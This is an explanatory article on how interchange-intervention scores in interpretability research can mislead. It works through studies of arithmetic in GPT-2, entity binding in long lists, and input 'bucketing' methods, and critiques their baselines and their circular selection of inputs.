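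That target includes the network's mistakes, so it is useful for predicting the network's output rather than the right answer. Muratore and Mathis tested the method on school science questions with Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. On 589 pairs of questions not used in training, the network's output after a swap matched its own answer to the source question 94.8% of the time. On the 111 pairs where that answer was wrong, the match rate was 85.9%, compared with 72.1% when they trained on the correct answers instead.

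How the output is scored can also change a result considerably. In a test on two-digit addition, the variable was whether the units carry a one into the tens. Swaps succeeded 46.3% of the time when scored by the number the network wrote out, but 71.3% when scored by whether it ranked the sum with the carry higher than the sum without it. Chance on the second measure is 50%.

The new measure does not test the mechanism, because a distribution over answers is still an output. Activations that held the three numbers separately would still pass as holding their sum. Muratore and Mathis, who continue to report IIA alongside the new measure, acknowledge that more than one part of the activations may support the same swaps, and that a swap can change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the variable. Their approach mainly avoids claiming an algorithm that the score did not test, which does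 not solve the original problem for someone who wants an algorithm to simulate.

### What a score of 70% could mean

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an alignment for which 70% of swaps succeed gives a mostly correct account of the network or could be completely misleading.

Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged can inflate the score less here than they could for Alpaca. Swapping X should leave the answer unchanged only when both prompts have the same X, which happens in 10% of pairs. For X + Y, the two prompts have the same sum in 6.7% of pairs. A 70% score on either variable therefore implies a success rate of at least about 67% on the swaps that should change the answer. For Alpaca's Mid-point Distance model, the same score implied only about 25%.

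But very different networks could produce that 70%. In one, 84% of the inputs form a group within which every swap works, and every other swap fails (0.84² is about 0.7). A person who knew the group could predict swaps inside it without error. In another, every input fails on 30% of its swaps with no discernible pattern, and restricting the inputs would not improve the predictions much.

Pîslar and colleagues took the gradual change between layers 4 and 11 as a sign that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. The average scores alone cannot establish this, since a network that partly merged the numbers on every input would also get partial scores. Geiger and others had earlier looked for the largest set of inputs on which a high-level model held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues considered that too rigid, because a single failed swap counted as total failure, so they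 allowed some failures and divided the inputs among several high-level models.

### Giving each input its own model

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a different high-level model to each. In an example from the paper, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6. The trivial model covers larger values of X. A combined model's strength is the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model, which is 60% here. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but zero strength, while assigning every input to one informative model gives full strength and that model's accuracy.

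To find the groups, the procedure tests swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The procedure ranks the inputs by their scores with all the others, then adds them to a group in that order, skipping any that would pull the group's average below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to the model it was built for and repeats with the remaining inputs. Because the procedure is greedy, it may miss a better division.

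The paper works through a small case in which the numbers can only be 1 or 2, so there are eight inputs and 28 pairs of inputs. Under one model, the pairs score 8 points in total, an IIA of 29%. With a threshold of 40%, the procedure keeps five of the inputs, whose ten pairs score 4.5 points, an IIA of 45%. No swap between the other three inputs succeeds under a second model, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model. The strength is five eighths. The network and the alignment did not change, and the IIA rose from 29% to 45% only because the procedure removed three inputs from the test.

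For the full task, the team ran the procedure at layer 7 with thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At 90% and above, combinations of models covered more inputs than any of their members alone. The combination of all the informative models was the strongest overall. At 80%, combinations no longer had an advantage over their members.

### Sixty-four logic problems

The second task was to evaluate short logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)", where X and Y are each true or false. A "not" can appear in each of three places, and the connective is "and" or "or", which gives 64 inputs when combined with the values of X and Y. GPT-2 small again learned to answer all of them correctly. It could work from the inside out or use De Morgan's laws to push the outer "not" inwards, turning the formula above into "X or not Y". The team wrote a dozen informative models, each with one variable from one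 of these methods, and examined layer 10.

At a threshold of 100%, no single model covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. The last column of the table adds a comparison that is not in the paper. It shows the largest share of inputs the same models could cover, with one group each, if the swaps had no effect on the network.

| Variables used | Inputs covered at 100% IIA | Coverage if swaps did nothing |
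|---|---|---|
| One variable | about 50% or less | 50% |
| "Not" before X; X after its own "not" | 75% | 75% |
| "Not" before X; X after its own and the outer "not" | 88% | 75% |

The last column follows from the structure of the task. Half of the 64 formulas have a "not" before X. Swapping that variable between any two of them replaces a value with an identical one, so inert activations would pass every such test, and these 32 inputs form a perfect group. Half of the other 32 have the same value for the second variable and form another perfect group of 16. Together the two groups contain 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

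The 75% result is therefore weak evidence that the network uses either variable. The 88% result is better evidence because it covers 56 inputs, eight more than inert swaps could, so at least some of its successes must come from swaps that changed the answer as predicted.

The lower thresholds have a similar problem. At 80%, each model alone covered all 64 inputs. But for the three variables in the table, a swap with no effect would already score about 75% over the full set, so an IIA of 80% implies success on only about 20% of the swaps that should change the answer. The addition task is much harder to pass this way, because only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share any one value of X.

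### Inputs chosen for their success

The groups contain the inputs whose swaps succeeded, and the reported accuracy comes from those same swaps. Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines it as naively using the same data to select a statistical question and answer it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientific authors and reviewers, notes that it often involves dividing a dataset into subgroups by a criterion related to the outcome.

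How much this matters depends on what the person wants to predict. The team tested every pair of inputs, so the scores for those 64 formulas have no sampling error. Large perfect groups are also unlikely to arise by chance. If 30% of swaps failed at random, the largest group with no failures would have about eight members out of 64 inputs, or about 15 out of 1,000. Groups of around 32 formulas need another cause, which may be the network's computation or just the shared values described above.

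The scores are much weaker evidence about inputs outside the list. Pîslar and colleagues report no test on held-out inputs. They trained the alignments on 256,000 pairs from the same 1,000 sums and on 4,096 pairs from the same 64 formulas, which is the number of ordered pairs 64 formulas can form. A stricter test of the addition result would use 800 of the sums to fit the alignments and choose the groups, then predict the results of swaps among the other 200.

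Choosing the best of many alignments adds another bias. The team trained more than 200 for the addition task, across layers, sizes and variables. Asiaee warns that ordinary error margins are too optimistic for the best-looking of many candidates, and suggests dividing the permitted error rate among them. With 1,000 randomly drawn swaps and one of Asiaee's simpler formulas, that would widen a 95% margin from 4.3 percentage points to 6.7 for the best of 200. It would not correct for choosing the inputs after seeing which ones succeeded. There are far too many possible groups of inputs to divide an error rate among, so testing on new inputs is simpler.

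### Knowing which model applies

A combined model's score counts only swaps within a group, so it doesn't support predictions about swaps between groups. Anyone using the model to predict a swap must therefore know which groups the base and the source belong to. Strength also overstates how many swaps the account covers. In the logic task, no group exceeds about half of the inputs, so a combined model with a strength of 75% covers at most about 31% of randomly chosen swaps, and one with a strength of 88% covers at most about 39%.

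The procedure also produces lists of inputs, with no rule for deciding which list an input belongs to. The division by the size of X is easy to remember, but Pîslar and colleagues made it up to illustrate the definition. A person could look up 64 formulas on a sheet of paper, but a list of 1,000 sums is impractical to use by hand, and neither list covers new inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which builds on this work, trains a classifier to assign unseen inputs to groups, but a person can use that classifier in a simulation only if its rule is simple enough to follow.

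## Finding names in long lists: a simple rule that holds at the ends and fails in the middle

For some tasks, a person can tell at a glance whether a high-level model applies. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to keep track of which name goes with which food, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding in lists of up to 20 entries. A simple rule that had worked for very short lists still predicted the effect of swaps at the beginning and end of a long list, but it usually failed in the middle.

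### Strong evidence from lists with no middle

The rule is to find the position of the entry that the question mentions, then read off the answer at that position. Pie is in the second entry, so the answer is the second name, Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism and describe it as the prevailing view of binding before their study.

Early support came from lists of two names. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told LLaMA-30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. The network answered at least 99% of questions correctly. They found that it marks a name and its country with matching tags, vectors added to the activations. When they exchanged the countries' tags, which should pair each person with the wrong country, accuracy fell to 3% or less.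 Exchanging the names' tags as well restored it to at least 97%. These accuracies are adjusted for the network's bias towards certain answers and are not IIA, but with only two candidate answers, an accuracy of 3% means that the network gave the predicted wrong answer about 97% of the time.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) connected such tags to order. It used 80 stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, all of which Llama-3-70B had answered correctly. Copying the finished answer from one story (the source) into another (the base) changed the output as predicted in all 80 cases, which is no more surprising than the complete-sum model's 100%. Swaps at earlier layers were more informative because they consistently changed the output to a drink that was neither story's answer, but had the same position in the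 base story as the source's answer had in the source.

In a list of two, every entry is either first or last, so a score from such a list can't show how well the rule works for entries in the middle.

Studies with seven entries gave weaker support. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found 72 attention heads, the components that move information between words, that matched Llama-7B's full accuracy on a task with seven boxes. They gave these heads a "faithfulness" of 1.00 because the heads and the full model had the same ordinary accuracy, 66%. That score doesn't measure how often the positional rule predicts the result of a swap.

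Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, edited the activations of Llama2-7B to move a box's tag one step at a time along the direction that encodes order. In one example, the steps should have produced stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The network repeated "map" in place of "coat" but gave the other five correctly. Dai and colleagues explain that such repeats occur because the network stores order as ranges along a continuous line, so a step can fall short of the next range or overshoot it.

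### One swap and three different answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two alternatives to the positional mechanism and designed swaps that distinguish all three. In their example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves.

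| Mechanism | What it stores | Value from the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the entry in question | Second | jam |
| Lexical | The word in the question | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word | pie | pie |

Without a swap, all three mechanisms give tea. In one of the paper's experiments, the network answered 98% of questions correctly without a swap, so a person simulating any of the three mechanisms would have predicted 98% of those answers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls the lexical mechanism perhaps the most intuitive one. Someone who adopted it for that reason would predict ale after the swap, but the network might well output jam.

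The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, but it is useful because a language model processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the network computes the activations for "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so they cannot record what Tim loves. The activations for "tea", however, can include a pointer back to "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the network can follow that pointer to the name.

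A swap would give the same result whether it copied the finished answer, "pie", or a pointer to it. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base. Copying a finished answer would still produce "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. Swapping at the layer they had chosen did not make the network output "cod", but swapping one layer later did, so the earlier layer held a pointer.

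### Twenty entries

The main experiments covered ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most tasks had three items per entry, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. The team ran two of the tasks on all nine models, and all ten tasks on two of the models. Each swap replaced the network's entire activation vector at the last word of the prompt, so all three stored values changed together. The method needs no trained alignment map, which removes one possible source of inflated scores.

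When the source's question concerned the first or last of 20 entries, the positional rule predicted the network's answer well. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest, in proportions that depended on the question. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer was the first item in its entry, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when it was the last. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from entries close to the one the positional rule picked. *Bucketing the Good Apples* later recovered this split between the ends and the middle automatically.

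The no-effect baseline is zero here if the network answers the base correctly, because none of the three mechanisms predicts the base's own answer.

An average over all positions would hide the difference between the ends and the middle. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the test with 20 entries and found that the positional rule predicted 26.2% of Gemma-2-2B's answers across all the tasks. If, for illustration, the rule succeeded on 90% of swaps at the two ends and 20% everywhere else, it would score 27% on a list of 20 and 90% on a list of two, even though the network handled end and middle positions the same way in both lists.

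Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every list length from 3 to 20 entries and found that the rule's success in the middle declined steadily as the lists grew. To check whether longer text was the cause, they padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until all the prompts were equally long. The results changed little, so the number of entries mattered more than the number of words. A score from short lists may therefore not hold for longer ones, even if the added entries look just like the old ones.

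### Mixing the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues next built a high-level model that uses all three values at once, following the approach that Pîslar and colleagues used for GPT-2. It doesn't choose one mechanism for each input. Instead, every entry $i$ in the list gets a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

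Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a weight to the score of a single entry. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring entries. Its width $\sigma$ is a quadratic function of $i_P/n$, where $n$ is the number of entries, and is largest when $i_P$ is near the middle of the list.

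Suppose that in the four-entry example the bell curve adds 1, 2, 1 and 0 to the four entries, the lexical term adds 2 to Ann's entry, and the reflexive term adds 1 to Pete's. The scores are then 3, 2, 2 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of about 56% for ale, 21% each for jam and pie, and 3% for tea.

For a list of 20, the formula has 44 numbers to learn: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers for the width of the curve. The team ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, or 1.2 million in all, and averaged the network's probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, the combined model's probabilities showed an average agreement of 95%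 with the network's on the test combinations.

### What 95% agreement measures

This 95% is not an IIA. It measures the similarity between two probability distributions, here the network's probabilities $p_i$ and the high-level model's probabilities $q_i$. With $m_i$ as the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right).$$

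It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. The subtracted quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A few made-up cases with two possible answers show how far the measure can differ from IIA, which checks only whether the top answers match.

| Network: ale, jam | High-level model: ale, jam | Same top answer? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | Yes | 100% |
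| 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% | No | 97% |
| 60%, 40% | 100%, 0% | Yes | 76% |
| 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | No | 0% |

A high-level model whose top answer is always wrong could still score 97%, while one whose top answer is always right could score only 76% because it is overconfident.

Averaging over 150 swaps makes the score an even weaker guide to individual answers. If the network were sure of ale on half the swaps and sure of jam on the other half, the average would be 50% for each. A high-level model that always gave 50% to each would match that average, but anyone using it to predict the answer to a particular swap would be right only about half the time. The 95% therefore shows that the combined model matches how answers are distributed over many swaps, but it doesn't show how often someone could use the model to predict the next answer.

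The measure is still useful for comparing versions of the same model. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, grouped by which item in the entry the question asks for.

| Version | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional term limited to one entry | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
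| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Spread-out positional term alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Original positional rule | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every entry | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the positional term lowers the scores sharply in every column, so the positional mechanism matters even though the rule based on it often fails. The bell curve is also a good approximation, since replacing it with the network's measured positional distributions raised the scores only to between 0.96 and 0.98. Similar fits for a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

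The original rule averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading probability equally over all 20 entries. This comparison understates how good the rule is, because the rule puts all its probability on one entry and the measure heavily penalises confident errors. Spreading the same positional prediction over nearby entries, without using the other mechanisms, raises the average to about 0.76. The original rule also gets more answers right than random guessing does. It was right on about 26% of Enouen and Galhotra's swaps, while a random choice among 20 entries would be right on 5%.

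### Longer text and newer networks

To make the lists more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the entries. The mix of mechanisms in Gemma-2-2B changed little when the length increased tenfold. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became blurrier. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except at the first entry. The team suggests this could help explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. Varying the wording of each entry made almost no difference.

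These tests measured how often each mechanism predicted the answer. They did not produce a new similarity score for the fitted formula, so the 95% score applies only to lists of 20 without filler. The formula cannot make a full prediction for a list of 30 because it has no lexical or reflexive weights for the last ten places.

The mix also varies between networks. Enouen and Galhotra tested 22 of them, and the positional rule predicted at most 46.0% of the answers, in Qwen2.5-72B. In Gemma-4-12B it predicted 12.7%, and 40.3% of the swaps had no effect. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 networks that encode word position the same way at every layer. In the nine networks that vary the encoding between layers, as many newer designs do, the lexical or reflexive mechanism was more common. Training data can matter too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that a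 model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images matched items by content.

Differences like these can help predict ordinary answers. Enouen and Galhotra expected networks that match by content to confuse similar items, and tested this on small networks that differed only in design. Each prompt was a long text containing four numbers, each labelled with four words, and the network had to give one of the numbers. When the labels shared two words, a network with position encoding and full-length attention at every layer was right 84.6% of the time. A network without position encoding in its long-range layers relied less on the positional mechanism and was right 57.4% of the time. An intermediate design scored 75.4% although it relied on position at least as much as the first network, so the mechanisms explain only part of the difference.

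### Whether a person can still run the better model

A person can apply the positional rule in seconds by counting to the right place and reading the answer. The combined model takes much more work, because the person must find three entries, look up their weights, work out the width of the bell curve, calculate its height at 20 places, and convert 20 scores into probabilities. Someone with a table of the 44 numbers and a calculator could finish in reasonable time, so the model may still count as simulatable in Lipton's sense, but few people could do it in their heads. A spreadsheet would make it easy, but someone with a computer could instead perform the swap itself, since Gemma-2-2B is small enough to run on a laptop.

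The ablation scores suggest where a person could simplify the formula. If the question asks for the first item in an entry, dropping the lexical term lowers similarity by only one point. If it asks for the last item, dropping the reflexive term lowers it by two. Either choice removes 20 of the 44 numbers. A rougher version needs no arithmetic. A person would use position at the ends of the list. In the middle, they would follow the pointer for a first item or look up the word for a last item, and expect some answers to come from entries near the positional one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not score this shortcut or test whether people could use it. The 95% applies to the full formula, so measuring the shortcut's accuracy would require a new count of correct predictions, separately for the ends and the middle.

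## Sorting inputs by success: where a middling score comes from

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the difference between the ends and the middle of a list by breaking their results down by position. A researcher who doesn't know which property of the inputs matters can instead test swaps between many pairs of inputs, group the inputs whose swaps with one another succeed, and then look for what they have in common.

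### The largest set without a failure

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) worked this way in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied how BERT, an early Google language model, decides whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, which names a broader category in one sentence than in the other. "She owns a pug" implies "she owns a dog", but negation reverses the direction, so "she does not own a dog" implies "she does not own a pug". Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the first sentence has the narrower or the broader word. The output step reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not". A swap between two examples with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged, and any other swap should reverse it.

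After a partial search of 36 locations in the network, they chose one and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 examples. They linked two examples when the swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then searched for sets in which every member was linked to every other. The largest set had 98 members, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. Together the four hold 9% of the examples. If the swaps had only scrambled the answers, the expected number of sets with more than 20 members would have been less than one hundred-millionth. The largest set used only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower words, which suggests that its members are related in meaning.

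Scrambled answers are a weak baseline, though. If the swaps had done nothing, all the examples with the same relation would have formed a perfect set. Because the two relations were about equally common, such a set would have had more than 1,300 members, over ten times as many as the largest set Geiger, Richardson and Potts found. They therefore accepted a set only if it contained both relations, so that some of its successful swaps had changed the answer. They called a result without such swaps vacuous, because it does not guarantee that the swapped activations play any part in the answer.

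Work in 2020 and 2021 relied on such perfect sets, a standard that Pîslar and colleagues rejected as too rigid. This standard can greatly understate how many inputs the high-level model describes. Suppose 1,000 inputs all follow the model, but one pair in 100 fails at random. A perfect set must leave out at least one member of every failed pair, so the largest one has only about 350 inputs. A reader would conclude that the model describes about a third of the inputs, although it describes all of them with a little noise.

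### Allowing a few failures

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026, keeps the links but relaxes the standard. The method first discards the inputs that the network answers wrongly, as in the Llama study of months and sums. It then finds an alignment, either with DAS or by swapping a whole activation vector. The method is for alignments whose IIA falls between chance and nearly perfect. If the IIA is nearly perfect, the high-level model may need no further work, and if it is at chance, the alignment is probably useless.

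The researcher then tests every pair in a sample of inputs and links two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions. A bucket is a set in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. Finding the largest bucket exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links. From each start, it repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of links highest, and stops when any addition would bring the share below 98%. It keeps the largest of the ten resulting buckets, removes that bucket's inputs from the sample and repeats. The remaining inputs form a final group of poorly explained inputs.

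The threshold sets the success rate inside a bucket at about 98% in advance, so the informative results are the bucket's size and what its members share. Allowing 2% of pairs to fail can also admit inputs that don't belong. A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and an input that fails with all 99 others accounts for exactly 2% of them.

The last step is to train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to a bucket. The classifier can use properties that a person can label, such as an item's position in a list, or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the classifier works on new inputs, the bucket reflects a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

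### Link density and IIA

Link density, the share of pairs with a link, is stricter than IIA because a pair that works in only one direction gets no credit. Pîslar and colleagues gave such pairs half credit, which makes the average equal to IIA. The relation between the two measures is simple for a high-level model with one variable. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that work in both directions and $h$ the share that work in exactly one. Leaving out swaps of an input with itself,

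$$\mathrm{IIA} = d + \frac{h}{2}.$$

Density therefore cannot exceed IIA. It is lowest when every failed swap falls on a different pair. In that case $h = 2(1 - \mathrm{IIA})$, and substituting this into the equation gives the lower limit:

$$2\,\mathrm{IIA} - 1 \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \mathrm{IIA}.$$

An IIA of 78% is thus compatible with a density from 56% to 78%. A density of 24%, which sounds like a failed explanation, is compatible with an IIA as high as 62%. If the two directions succeed independently and equally often, that density gives an IIA of about 49%.

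### A formula with two branches

In the first experiment, the team trained GPT-2 small on rows of six symbols, $t_0$ to $t_5$. The correct answer is true if $t_2 \neq t_4$ and $t_0 \neq t_5$, or if $t_1 = t_3$. Each of the three comparisons is true half the time. The first two form one branch of the formula, and the third forms the other. The network reached 99.7% accuracy.

The team deliberately started from a trivial model. Unlike the model in the addition experiment, this one could not score 100% everywhere, because DAS could use only one dimension at one place in the text, which cannot carry everything the answer depends on. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the end of the prompt and a weaker one, with an IIA of about 0.78, earlier in the prompt.

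The two buckets explain the accuracy of 0.78. One consists mostly of inputs for which the two-comparison branch is false, so their answer is the third comparison. In the other, the branch is true. The earlier location apparently holds the third comparison, which can stand in for the final answer only when the branch is false. Geiger and colleagues describe the general problem in *Causal Abstraction*, where an abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same internal value but the high-level model gives them different ones.

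We can calculate what the score should be if this account is right. The table assumes that the three comparisons are independent.

| Base and source | Share of swaps | Success if the location holds only the third comparison | Success if the swap does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch false in both | 56% | 100% | 50% |
| Branch true in both | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Branch true in one of them | 38% | 50% | 50% |
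| All swaps | 100% | 81% | 53% |

The predicted 81% is close to the measured 78%, so one missing distinction accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. The failures mostly depend on the value of the branch in the two inputs, so someone who knows both values can tell which swaps are safe to predict.

The bucket where the branch is false provides better evidence than the one where it is true. When the branch is false, both answers are equally common, so a swap with no effect would succeed only half the time. A 98% success rate therefore implies at least 96% success on the swaps that should change the answer. When the branch is true, the answer is true for every input. Swapping the answer between two such inputs should change nothing, so this bucket is vacuous by the 2020 standard.

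The team then repeated the procedure with the branch as its own variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at one location and a weaker one at an earlier location. In the weaker alignment's main bucket, $t_2 \neq t_4$ is always false, so the branch is always false too, and swaps inside the bucket should not change anything either. Better evidence comes from the nearly perfect score for the branch and from a separate search that found $t_2 \neq t_4$ itself at the earlier location. Even the nearly perfect score needs a baseline, because only 19% of branch swaps should change the answer; the third comparison often makes the answer true regardless of the branch.

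The team concluded from these results that the network follows the formula as written, rather than an equivalent one that first combines the third comparison with each of the others. The final high-level model has three comparisons and one intermediate step, and a person can simulate it in seconds.

### Places in a list of ten

The second experiment returned to retrieving names from lists, where the positional rule competes with two other mechanisms. Each prompt contained ten entries such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled a cup. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered more than 98% of these correctly. The team took 512 correctly answered prompts and, for every pair, swapped the whole layer-15 activation vector at the last word.

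Only 24% of the pairs had a link. Some of those links are uninformative, because both inputs in about a tenth of the pairs concern the same place in the list. The positional rule predicts no change when swapping within those pairs, so swaps with no effect could account for up to 10 of the 24 percentage points.

The main bucket consisted mostly of prompts that asked about an entry near the beginning or at the end. A classifier given only the entry's position learned to accept the first three positions and the last, and to reject the other six. Among the new prompts it accepted, IIA was 90% and link density 81%. A classifier that used features from inside the network reached 98% and 97%. The gap suggests that the activations contain information beyond position about when the abstraction works. The gap also depends on how many prompts each classifier accepts, since a more selective one can score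 higher by rejecting doubtful cases.

This bucket contains several values of the variable, unlike the bucket of always-true answers. If the four accepted places are equally common, a quarter of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The 90% then implies that at least 87% of the other swaps succeed.

For the simple rule, an IIA of 90% and a density of 81% imply that about 18% of the accepted pairs worked in one direction only and about 1% failed in both. Almost every failing pair therefore still worked in one direction. This matters for anyone who uses the buckets, because a link has no direction, unlike a swap.

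Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that success depended on which position the source's question asked about. If the same holds here, copying from a question about the first entry into a question about the sixth should usually follow the positional rule, while the reverse swap should usually fail. The method does not link these two prompts, and it leaves the question about the sixth entry outside the bucket. Someone planning one particular swap could therefore check only the source and use the rule more widely than the buckets suggest.

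### Languages spoken in cities

The third experiment used *RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) that tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a thing from other facts about it. For a city, the facts include its language, country, continent and time zone. If an alignment for language is good, then after a swap from Madrid into Paris, the network should give Spanish as the language of Paris but still place Paris in France. Huang and colleagues average the scores on these two requirements. They caution that some facts may not be fully separable inside a network, in which case no alignment could score perfectly on both.

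*Bucketing the Good Apples* trained a version of DAS on both requirements at once, using Llama-3.1-8B. It sampled questions about language five times as often as questions about the other facts, to push the search towards moving the language. IIA for language on held-out data was still only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs had links. But two of the buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each had an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low score.

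Those 98% scores are almost uninformative because they come from swaps between English-speaking cities. Copying Sydney's language into London, for example, should leave London's language as English. Someone who relies on this bucket can predict only that an English answer will stay English. That prediction doesn't require a high-level model, and it doesn't help someone who wants to change the answer to Spanish.

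The buckets are also small. A bucket with a share $e$ of the cities contains about $e^2$ of the pairs. Only about 10% of all pairs have links, and nearly every pair inside a bucket has one, so the English bucket can hold at most about 32% of the cities, and the two buckets together at most about 45%.

The team's explanation is that training isolated the language only by collapsing it, so the swapped part of the activations keeps a few coarse groups but loses the finer detail needed to move between languages. A part with no effect would produce much the same results, because swaps between cities with the same language would succeed and all others would fail. The search would then extract the most common language first and the second most common next. The team saw this order, with English first and Spanish second, provided that these are the two most common languages in the sample. A part with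 no effect would also satisfy the second requirement perfectly, since swapping it could not disturb the country or the time zone.

The results of swaps between languages could distinguish between the two explanations. If the answer nearly always stays the same, the swapped part has little influence on it. If the answer often changes to something other than the source's language, the part has an influence but doesn't carry the language cleanly. Bucket scores can't show this because they leave out those swaps. The low overall score is therefore more useful than the high bucket scores, because it shows that this alignment is unreliable for predicting the effect of changing a city's language.

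The old requirement that a set contain both values would have ruled out a bucket with only one language, but it is not enough once a few failures are allowed. A bucket of 99 English-speaking cities and one Spanish-speaking city meets the requirement. If the swaps did nothing, only the 99 pairs that include the Spanish-speaking city would fail, and the bucket would still reach 98%. The simplest remedy is to report a separate success rate for the swaps that should change the answer. A researcher could also apply the 98% threshold to those swaps alone.

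### Recognising a bucket before making the prediction

A bucket can improve a forecast only if the person knows which inputs belong to it before seeing the result. Running the swaps to find out would reveal the result. The table shows whether each bucket's inputs can be identified in advance and whether the bucket contains any answer-changing swaps to predict. Its last column uses the no-effect baseline and assumes that the values inside a bucket are equally common.

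| Bucket | How a person could recognise a member | Values of the variable inside | Lowest success rate on answer-changing swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, branch false | Check two comparisons | True and false | 96% |
| Formula, branch true | Check two comparisons | True only | No such swaps |
| List, first three places or last | Count to the entry in question | Four places | 87% |
| Cities, English or Spanish | Know the city's language | One per bucket | No such swaps |

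All of these buckets are easy to recognise, but only two support useful predictions. For the list, the person needs to count to the right place in both prompts. The rule accepts about 40% of prompts, so it covers about 16% of random swaps. For the rest, we can either make no prediction or use a different high-level model.

The classifier with internal features is more accurate for the list, but using it is no longer a simulation, because someone has to run the network on both prompts, extract the activations and pass them through two further programs. That may be worthwhile for a researcher who plans thousands of edits and wants to know which ones to trust. A person with only the text of the prompts can use only the simple rule, which is 90% accurate. For the cities, a classifier with internal features assigned 90% of new cases to the right group. Its most important features matched the languages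 only loosely, so the grouping was much easier to understand from the lists of cities than from the features.

Unlike the groups in the GPT-2 addition study, these classifiers were tested on new inputs, which addresses the main criticism of those groups. But the new inputs closely resembled the old ones. In the list experiment, they had the same ten-entry format and drew on the same 20 names, 20 containers and 20 drinks. A rule that accepts the first three places and the tenth doesn't specify which places to accept in a list of 20.

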